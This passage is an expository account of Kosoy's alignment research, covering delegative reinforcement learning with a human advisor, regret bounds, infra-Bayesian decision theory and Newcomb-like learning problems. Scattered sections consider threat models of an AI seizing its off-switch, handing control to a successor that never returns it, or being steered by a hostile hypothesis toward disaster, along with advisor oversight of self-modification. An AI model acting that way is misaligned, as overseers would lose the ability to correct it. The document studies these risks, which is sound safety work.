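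An agent that always delegated would not achieve this. If no action is a trap, an advisor that acts at random can count as sane, and an agent that only copied it would have constant regret. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can do much better than its advisor without entering the traps the advisor avoids.

The regret bound is far from practical, though. Its constant grows at least as fast as N^(3/2). With 1,000 hypotheses and every other factor set to 1, the bound drops below the trivial value of 1 only for horizons longer than 10¹⁸ steps. The actual regret may be far lower, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The designer also has to know γ in advance to choose η and T. MIRI acknowledged that Kosoy's models still made many unrealistic simplifying assumptions, but reported her view that they already captured some of the most essential features of the problem.

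### Two candidate successors

Suppose an agent can do each day's work itself, for a reward of 0.5, or hand control to one of two successors, X and Y. One is safe, earns 1 and returns control in the evening. The other keeps control forever, and the reward from then on is 0. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to X being the safe one and 1/2 to Y.

Without help, the agent faces much the same problem as in the two-button example, except that it can also decline to choose and lose 0.5 a day. As γ approaches 1, every policy still has a regret of at least about one half under one of the two hypotheses.

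The example can also include a cautious advisor that knows which successor is safe. On 90% of the days when the advisor decides, it has the agent do the work itself, and on the other 10% it hands control to the safe successor. This advisor is ε-sane for ε = 0.05. Having the agent do the work is not a trap, because the agent can still use the safe successor later.

Suppose X is safe, and the agent draws "X is safe" as its first hypothesis. The best policy for it is to hand control to X. But under "Y is safe" the advisor would never do that, so the agent delegates. If the advisor has the agent do the work, the agent learns nothing, because both hypotheses gave this the same probability. The first time the advisor chooses X, the probability of "Y is safe" falls to zero. From then on the agent hands control to X every day without asking. (Had it drawn "Y is safe", it might have to wait for the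 next interval before doing so.)

The agent delegates ten times on average. On nine of those days it earns 0.5 instead of 1, losing 4.5 units of reward in total. Averaged over the agent's future, the loss is about 0.0045 for γ = 0.999 and 0.00045 for γ = 0.9999. An agent that always delegated would earn 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 a day, while this one eventually earns 1.

The agent has identified the safe successor without trying the harmful one, proving anything about either, or predicting what they will do. But this depends on the advisor. If the advisor cannot tell X from Y and chooses each on 5% of days, the advisor's first choice of a successor is the harmful one half the time. The theorem does not apply to such an advisor, and the agent would do just as well by choosing at random.

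### Optimality in a world with catastrophes

The commenter who had raised nuclear war against the 2018 agenda also pointed out a danger in drawing hypotheses at random. Suppose an agent gives a 5% chance to the hypothesis that starting a nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. Each time it draws a hypothesis, it has a 5% chance of drawing this one and starting a war. Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably reject the pro-war hypothesis first, because its initial, peaceful policy would lose value much faster if that hypothesis were true. She only suggested that this argument might be made rigorous.

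An agent with a sane advisor has a better defence. If it draws the pro-war hypothesis, it finds that the advisor would never start a war under the other hypotheses, so it delegates to the advisor, who does not start one. The defence fails if the probability of the true hypothesis has already fallen below η. The theorem's choice of η limits how small this risk can be. With two hypotheses and all constants set to 1, a risk bound of one in 10,000 requires η = 0.0001, which corresponds to a horizon of 10¹⁶ steps. For a shorter horizon, a designer can choose a smaller η than the theorem does and accept more delegation and a weaker regret bound.

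The commenter concluded more broadly that researchers should give up asymptotic optimality for decisions that affect all of civilization. An algorithm that comes close to the best policy in every environment of a broad class would probably be useless or cause very bad outcomes. The commenter preferred an agent that, like AIXI, maximizes expected value under a well-chosen prior. Such an agent might avoid disaster by using what it already knows.

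Kosoy answered that the optimality she wanted holds as γ approaches 1 and therefore counts permanent losses from early mistakes, while optimality in the limit of time can ignore them. She added that a Bayesian agent can do very badly in the actual world. For example, an agent that thinks raising its left arm might well send it to hell will never raise the arm and find out otherwise. She also thought a theory of intelligence should explain why agents succeed in our world, and an arbitrary prior does not explain this. The commenter agreed that the existence of a simple prior that works well in our world needs an explanation, but thought evolution could have found such a prior by trying many.

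Kosoy sketched an explanation that also bears on chains of successors. It involves a sequence of learners, each more powerful than the one before, such as evolution, humanity, individual people and perhaps an AI. The environment is favourable if the first learner rarely falls into traps, the second rarely does so after learning from the first's experience, and so on. Each successor could then explore safely because of what its predecessors had learned. The commenter doubted that our world is such an environment, though they did not object to studying environments of this kind. Most species have gone extinct, and an algorithm safe only in favourable environments might not be safe here.

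### Inferring safety from a good score

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published a long commentary on Kosoy's work that included her replies. One of his examples was an AI that might seize control of its own off-switch. A regret bound would rule this out indirectly, because the algorithm provably scores well on the objective and seizing the switch would score badly. Byrnes could not point to a particular flaw in this argument, but he found it suspiciously easy. Whenever he had considered a design that might reach general intelligence, he had thought it looked very hard to prove that it would accept correction.

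Kosoy compared the argument to cryptography. A theorem that a protocol is secure, given some mathematical assumption, covers every possible attack within the model, so nobody has to list them. Proving such theorems takes a lot of work, and so would developing safe protocols for AI.

Byrnes also objected that if algorithms of some class tend to acquire aims of their own while learning, and pursuing these aims lowers their score, nobody can prove a good regret bound for the whole class. A proof could succeed only for algorithms with some feature that prevents the problem, and it would have to include an explicit discussion of that feature. The regret proofs Byrnes knew of included no such discussion. He suspected that simple Bayesian updating would never reach human level and that a capable AI would need to learn which lines of thought to pursue. He considered such learning dangerous by default.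 Kosoy agreed that it was necessary and said she was trying to formalize it.

Kosoy argued that unwanted aims can enter even a Bayesian agent through its hypotheses. In her agenda's example, one hypothesis describes the real world and another describes a copy of it run by a hostile superintelligence. The two agree until a certain day, when the hostile hypothesis implies that the agent should do something disastrous. A delegating agent sees that the advisor would not do this if the other hypothesis were true, so it delegates, and the advisor's action counts against the hostile hypothesis. She noted that the attack might still succeed if the hostile hypothesis had become overwhelmingly more probable than the true one.

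The two positions are largely compatible. The comparison with cryptography explains what a regret bound is worth once it is proved, whereas Byrnes doubted that anyone could prove one for a capable algorithm without confronting the hard problems directly. His point also applies to successors. If a regret bound implies that an agent will not build a harmful successor, its proof must rely on something that lets the agent recognize one, such as the advisor in Delegative Reinforcement Learning.

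### Trusting the advisor

In 2018 Jessica Taylor, who helped develop reflective oracles, asked why anyone should assume an advisor who avoids catastrophes and sometimes acts optimally. Such an advisor would have to understand much of the AI's decision-making, including its models of the world.

Kosoy granted that an advisor that acts sensibly alone might not do so when taking over from an AI halfway through a plan, because the advisor would not know the reasoning behind the plan. She proposed that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning. An AI restricted to what the advisor might do would then have to keep one too. Taylor replied that this was only part of the problem, because an advisor that did not understand nuclear reactors could not be relied on to act sensibly if the AI set out to build one. Kosoy thought that an advisor would not build a reactor without seeing an explanation of how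 reactors work, and so neither would the AI.

The agenda applies the same idea to self-modification. At first the AI only suggests changes to its program. The advisor approves a change only if the AI explains in ordinary language why the change is safe and useful. Kosoy expected the explanations to be honest because the AI would choose them from those the advisor might have written.

The advisor would thus approve a successor based on an explanation, much as a proof-based agent approves one based on a proof. An explanation can describe how a successor works without listing its actions, so this is compatible with the Vingean principle. But it excludes any successor whose safety the advisor could not have explained. Of the four demands on a solution, the method does best at avoiding trial and error, provided the advisor is sane. It is weakest on trust in a stronger reasoner, because it assumes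 the advisor can judge one.

The agent reduces how often the advisor has to judge successors. Suppose the agent meets one candidate successor a day and has ten hypotheses about which features make a successor safe. The regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses and does not grow merely because there are more states, so the agent may learn the right rule from a few of the advisor's choices and apply it to thousands of other candidates. But the theorem requires the advisor to be sane about every candidate, including those it never sees. If the advisor's judgement fails for successors much smarter than itself, the guarantee does not cover them.

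Kosoy looked for weaker requirements. In one version, the advisor only has to avoid what it believes to be traps, and the agent then does as well as possible according to the advisor's beliefs. From the advisor's point of view, building such an agent is the best available strategy, though both the advisor and the agent may be wrong about the world.

In March 2021 Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle, which says that an AI should not make things worse, by the user's own expectations, than if the user had worked alone. In her scheme, the user keeps reporting how likely they are to succeed or fail, and when. Byrnes gave the example of a user whose chance of disaster in the next hour is at most 1%. If the AI draws five courses of action from its model of what the user might do and follows the most promising, the chance of disaster is at most about 5%. The AI takes over only if the expected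 benefit outweighs the added risk. The scheme no longer requires that the user never enter traps, but the user must estimate the danger accurately.

Kosoy herself wrote that relying on an advisor seems, from one perspective, to hide the difficulty elsewhere. Children can explore because their parents, who learned from earlier generations, know the dangers, but humanity as a whole had no advisor. Evolution supplied some of the knowledge, though it too must have started with none. One of her hypotheses was that people have survived mainly because it is hard for one person or a small group to lead everyone into a trap. She called this speculative and said it did not make her optimistic about surviving the risks of AI.

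## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses and how they are learned, 2020

The regret bound for Delegative Reinforcement Learning holds only if the true environment is one of the agent's N hypotheses. Kosoy's incomplete models did not need this assumption, but they lacked a good update rule, so an agent could use them only by fixing its whole policy in advance. In 2020 Appel set out to explain incomplete models in one short post, found that the mathematics did not quite work, and developed a more general theory with Kosoy, called infra-Bayesianism. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's forum name) and Vanessa Kosoy, presented the theory that August.

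### Sets of distributions and the worst case

An urn contains 100 balls, each red or black, and the agent does not know how many are red. A Bayesian needs a single probability for drawing red. An agent with Knightian uncertainty can instead keep every probability from 0 to 1 or, if it learns that at most 25 balls are red, every probability from 0 to 0.25. Both intervals are credal sets, closed convex sets of probability distributions, where "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. Convexity is natural here because an agent that considers two distributions possible and has no view on which is more likely has no reason to exclude a mixture of them.

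As with incomplete models, the agent judges a reward f that depends on the outcome by its lowest expected value over the credal set Φ,

> E_Φ[f] = min over μ in Φ of E_μ[f],

and chooses the option for which this is highest. This is the maximin rule. Kosoy and Appel describe it as a game against Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst distribution in Φ.

Filan asked Kosoy why an agent could not average over the set. For the urn, an even average gives red a probability of 1/2, so a ticket that pays \$1 on red is worth 50 cents. Under the maximin rule, that ticket is worth nothing because the urn may contain no red balls, and a ticket on black is worth nothing for the same reason. But half a share in each ticket is worth 50 cents, because it pays that amount whichever color is drawn. No single distribution produces these values, since it would have to give both red and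 black a probability of zero.

An average of distributions is also a distribution, so it still makes predictions about the parts of the world that a rule leaves open, as "copy" did for the first bit of each pair. Kosoy answered that an agent can work only with distributions it can compute, so a Bayesian agent is mistakenly certain that the world is simple enough to compute.

The agent can still use probabilities where it has them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a classical mixture of hypotheses, which has weights, from a Knightian mixture, which has no weights and lets Murphy choose the hypothesis. If the agent gives credal sets Φ₁, Φ₂, … the prior probabilities ζ₁, ζ₂, …, the value of f is ζ₁E_Φ₁[f] + ζ₂E_Φ₂[f] + …. Murphy picks a distribution from each set but cannot change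 the weights.

### How separate updates break a plan

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. An example from the 2020 introduction shows what goes wrong. (One payoff here is 0.1 instead of 0, to avoid a tie.) The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS, which pay these rewards:

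| Coin | Agent says | COPY | REVERSE HEADS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heads | heads | 1 | 0.1 |
| heads | tails | 0 | 1 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.5 |
| tails | tails | 1 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5. Matching the coin is worth 1 in COPY but 0.3 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees only 0.3. Always saying "heads" also guarantees 0.3, and saying the opposite of the coin guarantees 0. The agent therefore plans to say "tails" however the coin lands.

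The coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so Bayes' rule excludes neither. Saying "heads" now earns at least 0.1, while saying "tails" might earn 0, so the agent says "heads". This follows the policy of matching the coin, which the agent had rejected before the toss. The agent no longer considers that it would have earned less in REVERSE HEADS than in COPY if the coin had landed tails, which was the reason to do well in REVERSE HEADS on heads.

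Kosoy and Appel consider only deterministic policies, partly because randomizing requires random bits that the environment can neither read nor tamper with. Randomizing would not remove the conflict anyway. If the coin landed heads, the best plan made before the toss would be to say "heads" with probability about 26%, but after updating each environment separately, the agent would say it with probability about 53%.

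adamShimi points out another fault of separate updates, which is that they discard information about how well each distribution predicted the observation. Suppose one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.9 and another 0.01. After the update both are simply members of the set, and Murphy can choose the second as freely as the first.

### The scale factor and the constant

Kosoy and Appel solved both problems by adding two numbers to each distribution. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and b ≥ 0 is a constant. It gives a reward f the value

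> λ · E_μ[f] + b.

An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. When the agent makes an observation, it updates each a-measure as follows:

1. Multiply λ by the probability that μ gave to the observation, and condition μ on the observation.
2. Add to b the part of the expected reward that would have come from the branches now ruled out, given what the agent would have done there.

In the example, λ becomes 0.5 in both environments. The agent would have said "tails" on tails, so b becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent then compares its options on heads:

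| | λ | b | Say "heads" | Say "tails" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPY | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | | | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as planned. Its worst-case values are the same as those it calculated before the toss, because the constant includes the value of the branch that did not occur.

A final step rescales the a-measures so that a reward of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere is worth 1. Here this means subtracting 0.25 from both constants and doubling everything. For any observation, the values before and after the update satisfy

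> earlier value = c + s · updated value,

where c and s are the same for every choice the agent can still make. If s is positive, the choice with the highest updated value therefore also had the highest value in the earlier plan. This property is dynamic consistency. In the example c = 0.25 and s = 0.5, so "tails" has an updated value of 0.5 and "heads" of 0.1.

An ordinary Bayesian has only one a-measure, so its constant adds the same amount to every option and cannot affect the choice. The update then reduces to Bayes' rule. With several a-measures, the constants help determine which is the worst case.

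An infradistribution is a closed convex set of a-measures that satisfies the same normalization and some technical conditions. Two sets that give every reward function the same worst-case value count as the same infradistribution, since no decision could depend on the difference. Kosoy told Filan that she finds it more elegant to forget the sets and think of an infradistribution as a rule for assigning values to reward functions. The rule must never give a better reward function a lower value. It must also be concave, so a mixture of two reward functions is worth at least the average of their values, as with the half shares in the urn tickets. For an ordinary probability distribution, the mixture is worth exactly the average.

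The number s also replaces the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule. When an agent with a prior over several infradistributions makes an observation, it multiplies the weight of each by its own s, which measures how much reward is still at stake in the observed branch under that hypothesis. If nothing the agent does there can affect the worst case, s is zero and so is the hypothesis's new weight.

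### Dynamic consistency and tiling

An agent that updates each distribution separately has a reason to rewrite itself. Before the toss, it can foresee that it will say "heads" if the coin lands heads, which guarantees only 0.3. Binding itself to its plan, or building a successor that will follow the plan, would guarantee 0.5, so the change is worth making if it lowers the payoff by less than 0.2. Causal and evidential agents have the same kind of motive in counterfactual mugging, which Kosoy gave as another case where naive updating contradicts the original plan. An agent that updates a-measures already acts as its earlier self would have wanted, so it has nothing to gain from binding itself, and in this limited sense its way of updating tiles.

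However, dynamic consistency applies only to an agent that keeps running the same program with the same hypotheses, prior and reward. The agent may still want to rewrite itself to think faster or consider more hypotheses, and it cannot use the consistency theorem to tell whether a particular rewrite is safe. The theorem also gives it no grounds to trust a successor that has a different design or reasons better. Of the four demands from the work on proof-based agents, dynamic consistency helps only with preserving goals, and only by removing one motive for the agent to change its plans. Kosoy named self-improving agents as an application of infra-Bayesianism, but the update rule alone does not enable such an agent to reason about itself.

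To carry out the update exactly, the agent also has to know what it would have done in branches that did not occur. If it would have said "heads" on tails, the constants would be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and the better choice on heads would be "heads". As adamShimi notes, the theory does not explain how to compute these values.

### What the learner can guarantee

A hypothesis for an agent that acts has to say how the possible histories depend on its policy. Kosoy and Appel first called such a hypothesis a belief function, and later work calls it a law. In the simplest case, a law Λ assigns to every policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over histories. The value V(π, Λ) is the lowest expected discounted reward over that set. Infra-Bayesian regret is then

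> Regret(π, Λ) = max over π′ of V(π′, Λ) − V(π, Λ).

As with incomplete models, a class of laws is learnable if some family of policies π_γ, one for each γ, makes this regret tend to zero under every law in the class.

Now let ν be the true environment, and suppose it obeys Λ, so that whatever policy the agent follows, the resulting distribution over histories lies in Λ(π). The worst case is then no better than the truth, and so

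> V(π_γ, ν) ≥ V(π_γ, Λ) = max over π of V(π, Λ) − Regret(π_γ, Λ).

Because the regret tends to zero, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the best policy could guarantee given only that ν obeys Λ, up to a vanishing shortfall. If ν obeys several laws in the class, this holds for each of them, so the law with the highest guarantee gives the strongest lower bound on the agent's reward.

Suppose the left arm of a bandit pays with probability 0.7 and the right arm with probability 0.9. If the only true law in the class is "the left arm pays with probability at least 0.6", the agent has a guarantee of 0.6 and may pull the left arm forever. If the class also contains "the right arm pays with probability at least 0.85", the guarantee rises to 0.85 and the agent has to learn to pull the right arm.

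*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains why every class of such bandit laws is learnable. Murphy knows the agent's whole policy and may plan ahead, for instance by making a bad arm give high rewards until the agent settles on it. The agent can pull whichever arm has the best average reward so far and try the others less and less often. If some arm guarantees 0.6, its average will eventually be close to 0.6 or higher. The agent stays with a different arm only while that arm's average is at least as good, so Murphy can mislead the agent only by giving it rewards that average about 0.6 or more.

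Kosoy proved a more general result for laws with finitely many hidden states, where each action restricts the next state to a credal set of distributions. A class of these laws is learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does, which excludes traps. The two-button example is still unlearnable, because an ordinary environment is also a law. If a learnable class has countably many laws and each has a positive prior probability, an agent can learn by following the policy with the best prior-weighted worst-case value. Finding this policy is usually intractable, so theorists prefer results that hold for any policy with low regret.

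### Older theories of imprecise probability

Much of this had been developed earlier. Aryal and colleagues recount that Isaac Levi's 1980 work on credal probability helped establish sets of probability functions as a way to represent beliefs. Peter Walley's 1991 theory of lower previsions, which are lowest acceptable expected values, became a standard foundation for imprecise probability. Kosoy knew the general idea only vaguely when she started, and according to adamShimi, she and Appel learned of Walley's work only after finishing most of their own.

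Research on robust decision processes had also brought worst-case reasoning into reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In 2005, Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui in a separate paper, allowed a set of possible probabilities and sought the policy that does best under the least favourable ones. Kosoy and Appel added the constant b, the dynamically consistent update and a theory of learning which law holds. Their laws can also cover environments that depend on the agent's policy, whereas robust decision processes usually assume no such dependence.

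Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* explains how an agent can use sets of transition probabilities to simplify a large world by merging many detailed states into one. If an action succeeds with probability 0.7 in one state and 0.9 in another, its probability of success in the merged state can be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. A policy that does well in the smaller model has a performance guarantee in the full model, even though the agent never represents the full model.

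### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that assumes the worst could be paralysed, because almost anything might happen in the real world. A commenter on the introduction imagined a gambler playing a bandit in a world where a meteor could kill the gambler at any moment. The commenter wrote that an agent with Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend much of its time saying tearful goodbyes.

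The reply was that this depends on whether the uncertainty lies inside a hypothesis or between hypotheses. Suppose gambling earns 0.8 if there is no meteor and 0 if there is, while saying goodbye earns 0.1 either way. If a single credal set allows both possibilities, gambling guarantees nothing and the agent says goodbye. But if the agent gives 95% probability to a hypothesis that excludes the meteor and 5% to one that allows anything, gambling is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and the agent gambles. If saying goodbye were worthless too, the second hypothesis would give every action the same value and would not affect the choice.

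An infra-Bayesian agent is therefore pessimistic only about what each of its hypotheses leaves open. This answers the objection that pessimism would paralyse the agent, but the agent's behaviour then depends on whether it has hypotheses that limit the possible harm and gives them enough weight. In some settings, pessimism does not make the agent do worse. Kosoy pointed out that the maximin rule is optimal in a zero-sum game, where the opponent does want the agent to lose.

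A more serious problem arises when things go better than expected. *Performance guarantees* describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. The agent is guaranteed only what it could earn if everything it cannot predict went as badly as possible. Suppose this guarantee is 0.5, and unexplained good luck would let the agent earn 0.8. It could then lose up to 0.3 by touching the stove and still satisfy its regret bound. The same gap allows the foolish policy in *Subagent perfect minimax*.

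One suggested remedy is a law stating that events unrelated to the stove harm the agent by at most a certain amount on average. The period to average over is hard to choose. A law about any fixed period, such as ten steps or a thousand, is false in a world where runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer. A law about the agent's whole lifetime would have to depend on γ, and such laws can make a hypothesis class unlearnable. For example, an agent could test the law "after burning you for half your lifetime, the stove will turn things to gold" only by spending half its lifetime touching the stove.

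A commenter on *Performance guarantees* replied that touching the stove is a form of exploration, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. The commenter added that a natural learning algorithm follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made this worthwhile. This is a reason to expect sensible behaviour, but the regret bound does not require it. The commenter also proposed requiring the agent's policy to converge to one that remains optimal when the true law includes a little noise, but withdrew this stricter condition because two laws can both be true, one more detailed than the other, without sharing an optimal policy.

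### Must a hypothesis still contain the truth?

The guarantee still requires the true environment to obey some law in the class, so one could object that Kosoy and Appel have only moved the realizability assumption from environments to laws. A strict law guarantees more than a loose one but is more likely to be false. If a law requires the two bits in each pair to match, a single mismatch voids the guarantee.

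An example adapted from *Performance guarantees* shows the benefit of the move. At each step the agent earns 0.5 for action A or nothing for action B, plus 0.5 if the observation is good. Regardless of the agent's actions, the observation is bad when the step number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1) and good otherwise. About 61% of step numbers are square-free, so an agent that always takes A averages about 0.70 per step.

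One possible policy takes B as long as the observations follow this pattern, and switches permanently to A if they deviate. An ordinary learner whose hypotheses are environments with finitely many states may adopt this policy, because each hypothesis makes the full pattern extremely unlikely and so the policy has low regret under all of them. In the actual environment, however, the policy takes B forever and earns about 0.20.

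An infra-Bayesian learner may have in its class the law "every fourth and every ninth observation is good, and the others can be anything", which needs only finitely many states. Always taking A guarantees about 0.67 under this law, because Murphy can make at most two-thirds of the observations bad. The policy that takes B guarantees at most 0.20, because Murphy can produce the square-free pattern, so its regret is at least 0.47 and the learner cannot adopt that policy. The learner has no exact description of the sequence, yet its guarantee is within about 0.03 of the best possible reward.

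The law works here because it captures most of the good observations. *Performance guarantees* leaves open whether a class of laws can be small enough for an agent to use and still come this close in the environments the agent is likely to meet. Its author doubted that theory could settle this. The commenter thought it natural to assume that a rich and tractable prior exists. They argued that a resource-bounded version of Solomonoff's prior would be rich enough, and that the only obstacle is the difficulty of computing with it. They took the success of deep learning across many domains to suggest that simple algorithms can work with a similar prior.

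## Newcomb-like problems as infra-Bayesian hypotheses, 2020–2022

An ordinary environment responds only to the actions an agent takes, so it cannot represent a predictor who responds to the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel represented such predictors using sets of ordinary environments and the worst-case rule. Research from the same period shows how standard learning algorithms go wrong without a method like this.

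### What ordinary learners do

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies decision processes in which rewards and transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. One example is a self-driving car. If the car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers could not tell which, careful driving would probably do better. But once other drivers know that this kind of car is always careful, they cut it off, and its journeys take much longer.

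The learners in the study are value-based. They keep an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state, mostly take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try others. Q-learning is a standard algorithm of this kind.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes only box B, and fills B with probability p. A full B is worth 10 and the other box is worth 5. The expected rewards are then:

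> taking only B: 10p
>
> taking both boxes: 10p + 5
>
> the policy as a whole: p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is p = 1, which earns 10. But for any p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only B. A learner that keeps trying both actions learns this and moves towards taking both, which earns it only 5.

The general result concerns ratifiability, a notion from philosophical decision theory. Let q_π(a | s) be the expected future reward from taking action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes in a state has the highest q_π there. Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it takes the highest-valued action with a probability approaching 1, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In their Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

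This is consistent with Kosoy's earlier argument that AIXI learns to take one box when the game repeats. In Kosoy's version, the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy, and Bell and colleagues agree that an ordinary decision process can represent this. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while others read its probabilities from its code.

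A learner that stops exploring only has to meet the weaker condition that the actions it still takes are equally good. Always taking one box meets this condition, so such a learner may keep doing it, but only because it no longer tries taking both.

Every problem in which rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach one. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has predicted the agent's policy and waits in Damascus or Aleppo. The agent earns 10 if it goes to the other city and nothing if it meets Death. If the agent goes to Damascus with probability d, going there earns 10(1 − d) on average and going to Aleppo earns 10d. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. A learner that takes the action it estimates to be best, except for occasional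 exploration, never mixes evenly, so its policy never settles.

Softmax learners can follow a mixed policy, because they choose each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value. A "temperature" that falls over time makes them increasingly favour the action they estimate to be best. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, so that the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They ran at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for each of many cooling speeds. The learners reliably found the policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

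In other problems slow cooling does not help. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly. A softmax learner close to even mixing learns to mix less evenly, and they proved that its policy almost surely never converges. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays with the same probabilities as the learner, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. The learners kept shifting between actions, and those that took their favourite action 99% of the time did so in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner settles in this game.

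They suggest that a learner could avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies instead of actions. Aryal and colleagues later tested an infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb-like problems and cited the 2021 results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

### The Nirvana trick

Infra-Bayesian agents already choose whole policies, because Murphy sees the agent's policy before picking an environment. Diffractor and Vanessa used this in 2020 to make ordinary environments act like predictions. The method has three steps:

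1. For each policy the agent might have, describe an environment in which the predictor has predicted that policy and acted accordingly.
2. In that environment, give the agent infinite reward, called Nirvana, as soon as it does something the predicted policy would not do.
3. Put all these environments into one hypothesis and let Murphy choose among them.

If Newcomb's predictor is infallible, the hypothesis needs two environments, one in which box B is full and one in which it is empty.

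| | B full | B empty | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take only B | \$1,000,000 | Nirvana | \$1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

The agent takes only B. With Nirvana, Murphy avoids every environment in which the prediction is wrong, so each policy faces the environment in which it was correctly predicted. Without Nirvana, the worst case for either policy would be that box B is empty, so taking only B would guarantee nothing and the agent would take both boxes.

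Kosoy told Filan on AXRP (2021) that the infinite reward is consistent with everything the agent observes, because a reliable predictor's forecast never turns out to be false. The method also works for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Murphy then chooses which policy the predictor tries to read, and the predictor misreads it 1% of the time. One-boxing is worth \$990,000 and two-boxing \$11,000, as in the evidential and updateless calculations.

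Infinite reward works only if the agent's policy is deterministic. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between one box and two would contradict either prediction half the time. Its expected reward would then be infinite in both environments, so it would prefer tossing the coin to any definite choice. The agent can still use a coin that is part of the environment. In Death in Damascus, either fixed choice is worth nothing, while a fair coin that Death cannot foresee is worth 5, so the agent would give up any reward less than 5 to use one.

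In counterfactual mugging, Omega has predicted either that the agent would pay \$100 on tails or that it would refuse. Before the toss, the values are:

| | Omega predicted "pay" | Omega predicted "refuse" | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay on tails | 0.5 × \$10,000 − 0.5 × \$100 = \$4,950 | Nirvana | \$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | Nirvana | \$0 | \$0 |

The agent plans to pay, but Nirvana alone does not make it keep to the plan. If the coin lands tails and the agent updates each environment separately, paying has a worst case of −\$100 and refusing \$0, so it refuses. With the update rule for a-measures, the "pay" environment keeps a scale factor of 0.5 and a constant of \$5,000 from the heads branch. Paying is then worth −\$50 + \$5,000 = \$4,950, as before, and refusing is still worth \$0, so the agent pays.

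### Three kinds of hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel distinguished hypotheses by how much of the agent's policy can affect what happens.

| Hypothesis | Outcomes may depend on | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | the actions the agent takes | a two-armed bandit |
| Pseudocausal | also what the agent would do in other branches that have some chance of occurring | Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail |
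| Acausal | also what it would do in branches that never occur | transparent Newcomb with an infallible predictor |

A causal hypothesis corresponds to a set of environments. Murphy picks one, and it responds to the agent's actions in the same way whatever the agent's policy is. For a pseudocausal hypothesis Λ, which assigns a set of distributions Λ(π) to each policy π, the condition is:

> If a distribution μ is in Λ(π), and every history with positive probability under μ is also compatible with π′, then μ is in Λ(π′).

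Two policies that differ only in situations that never arise under μ must therefore both allow μ. Kosoy and Appel proved that adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and that removing the histories that end in Nirvana recovers the original. This is why the trick can represent Newcomb's problem with environments that do not depend on the agent's policy.

### Why transparent Newcomb fails

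In the transparent version, an infallible predictor fills B if and only if the agent would take only B on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Compare it with always taking both:

| | Prediction: only B if full, both if empty (B is full) | Prediction: always both (B is empty) | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only B if full, both if empty | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |
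| Always both | Nirvana | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

The problem arises in the second column of figures. If the agent has the better policy, the prediction "always both" is wrong only about what the agent would do if box B were full. B is empty, so the agent takes both boxes, as predicted, and never reaches Nirvana. Murphy can therefore use the false prediction without penalty, and both policies are worth \$1,000, though the better one should be worth \$1,000,000.

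The pseudocausal condition leads to the same result. The outcome "B is empty and the agent takes both" belongs to the policy of always taking both, but it is also compatible with the better policy. The condition therefore adds it to the outcomes Murphy may choose for the better policy.

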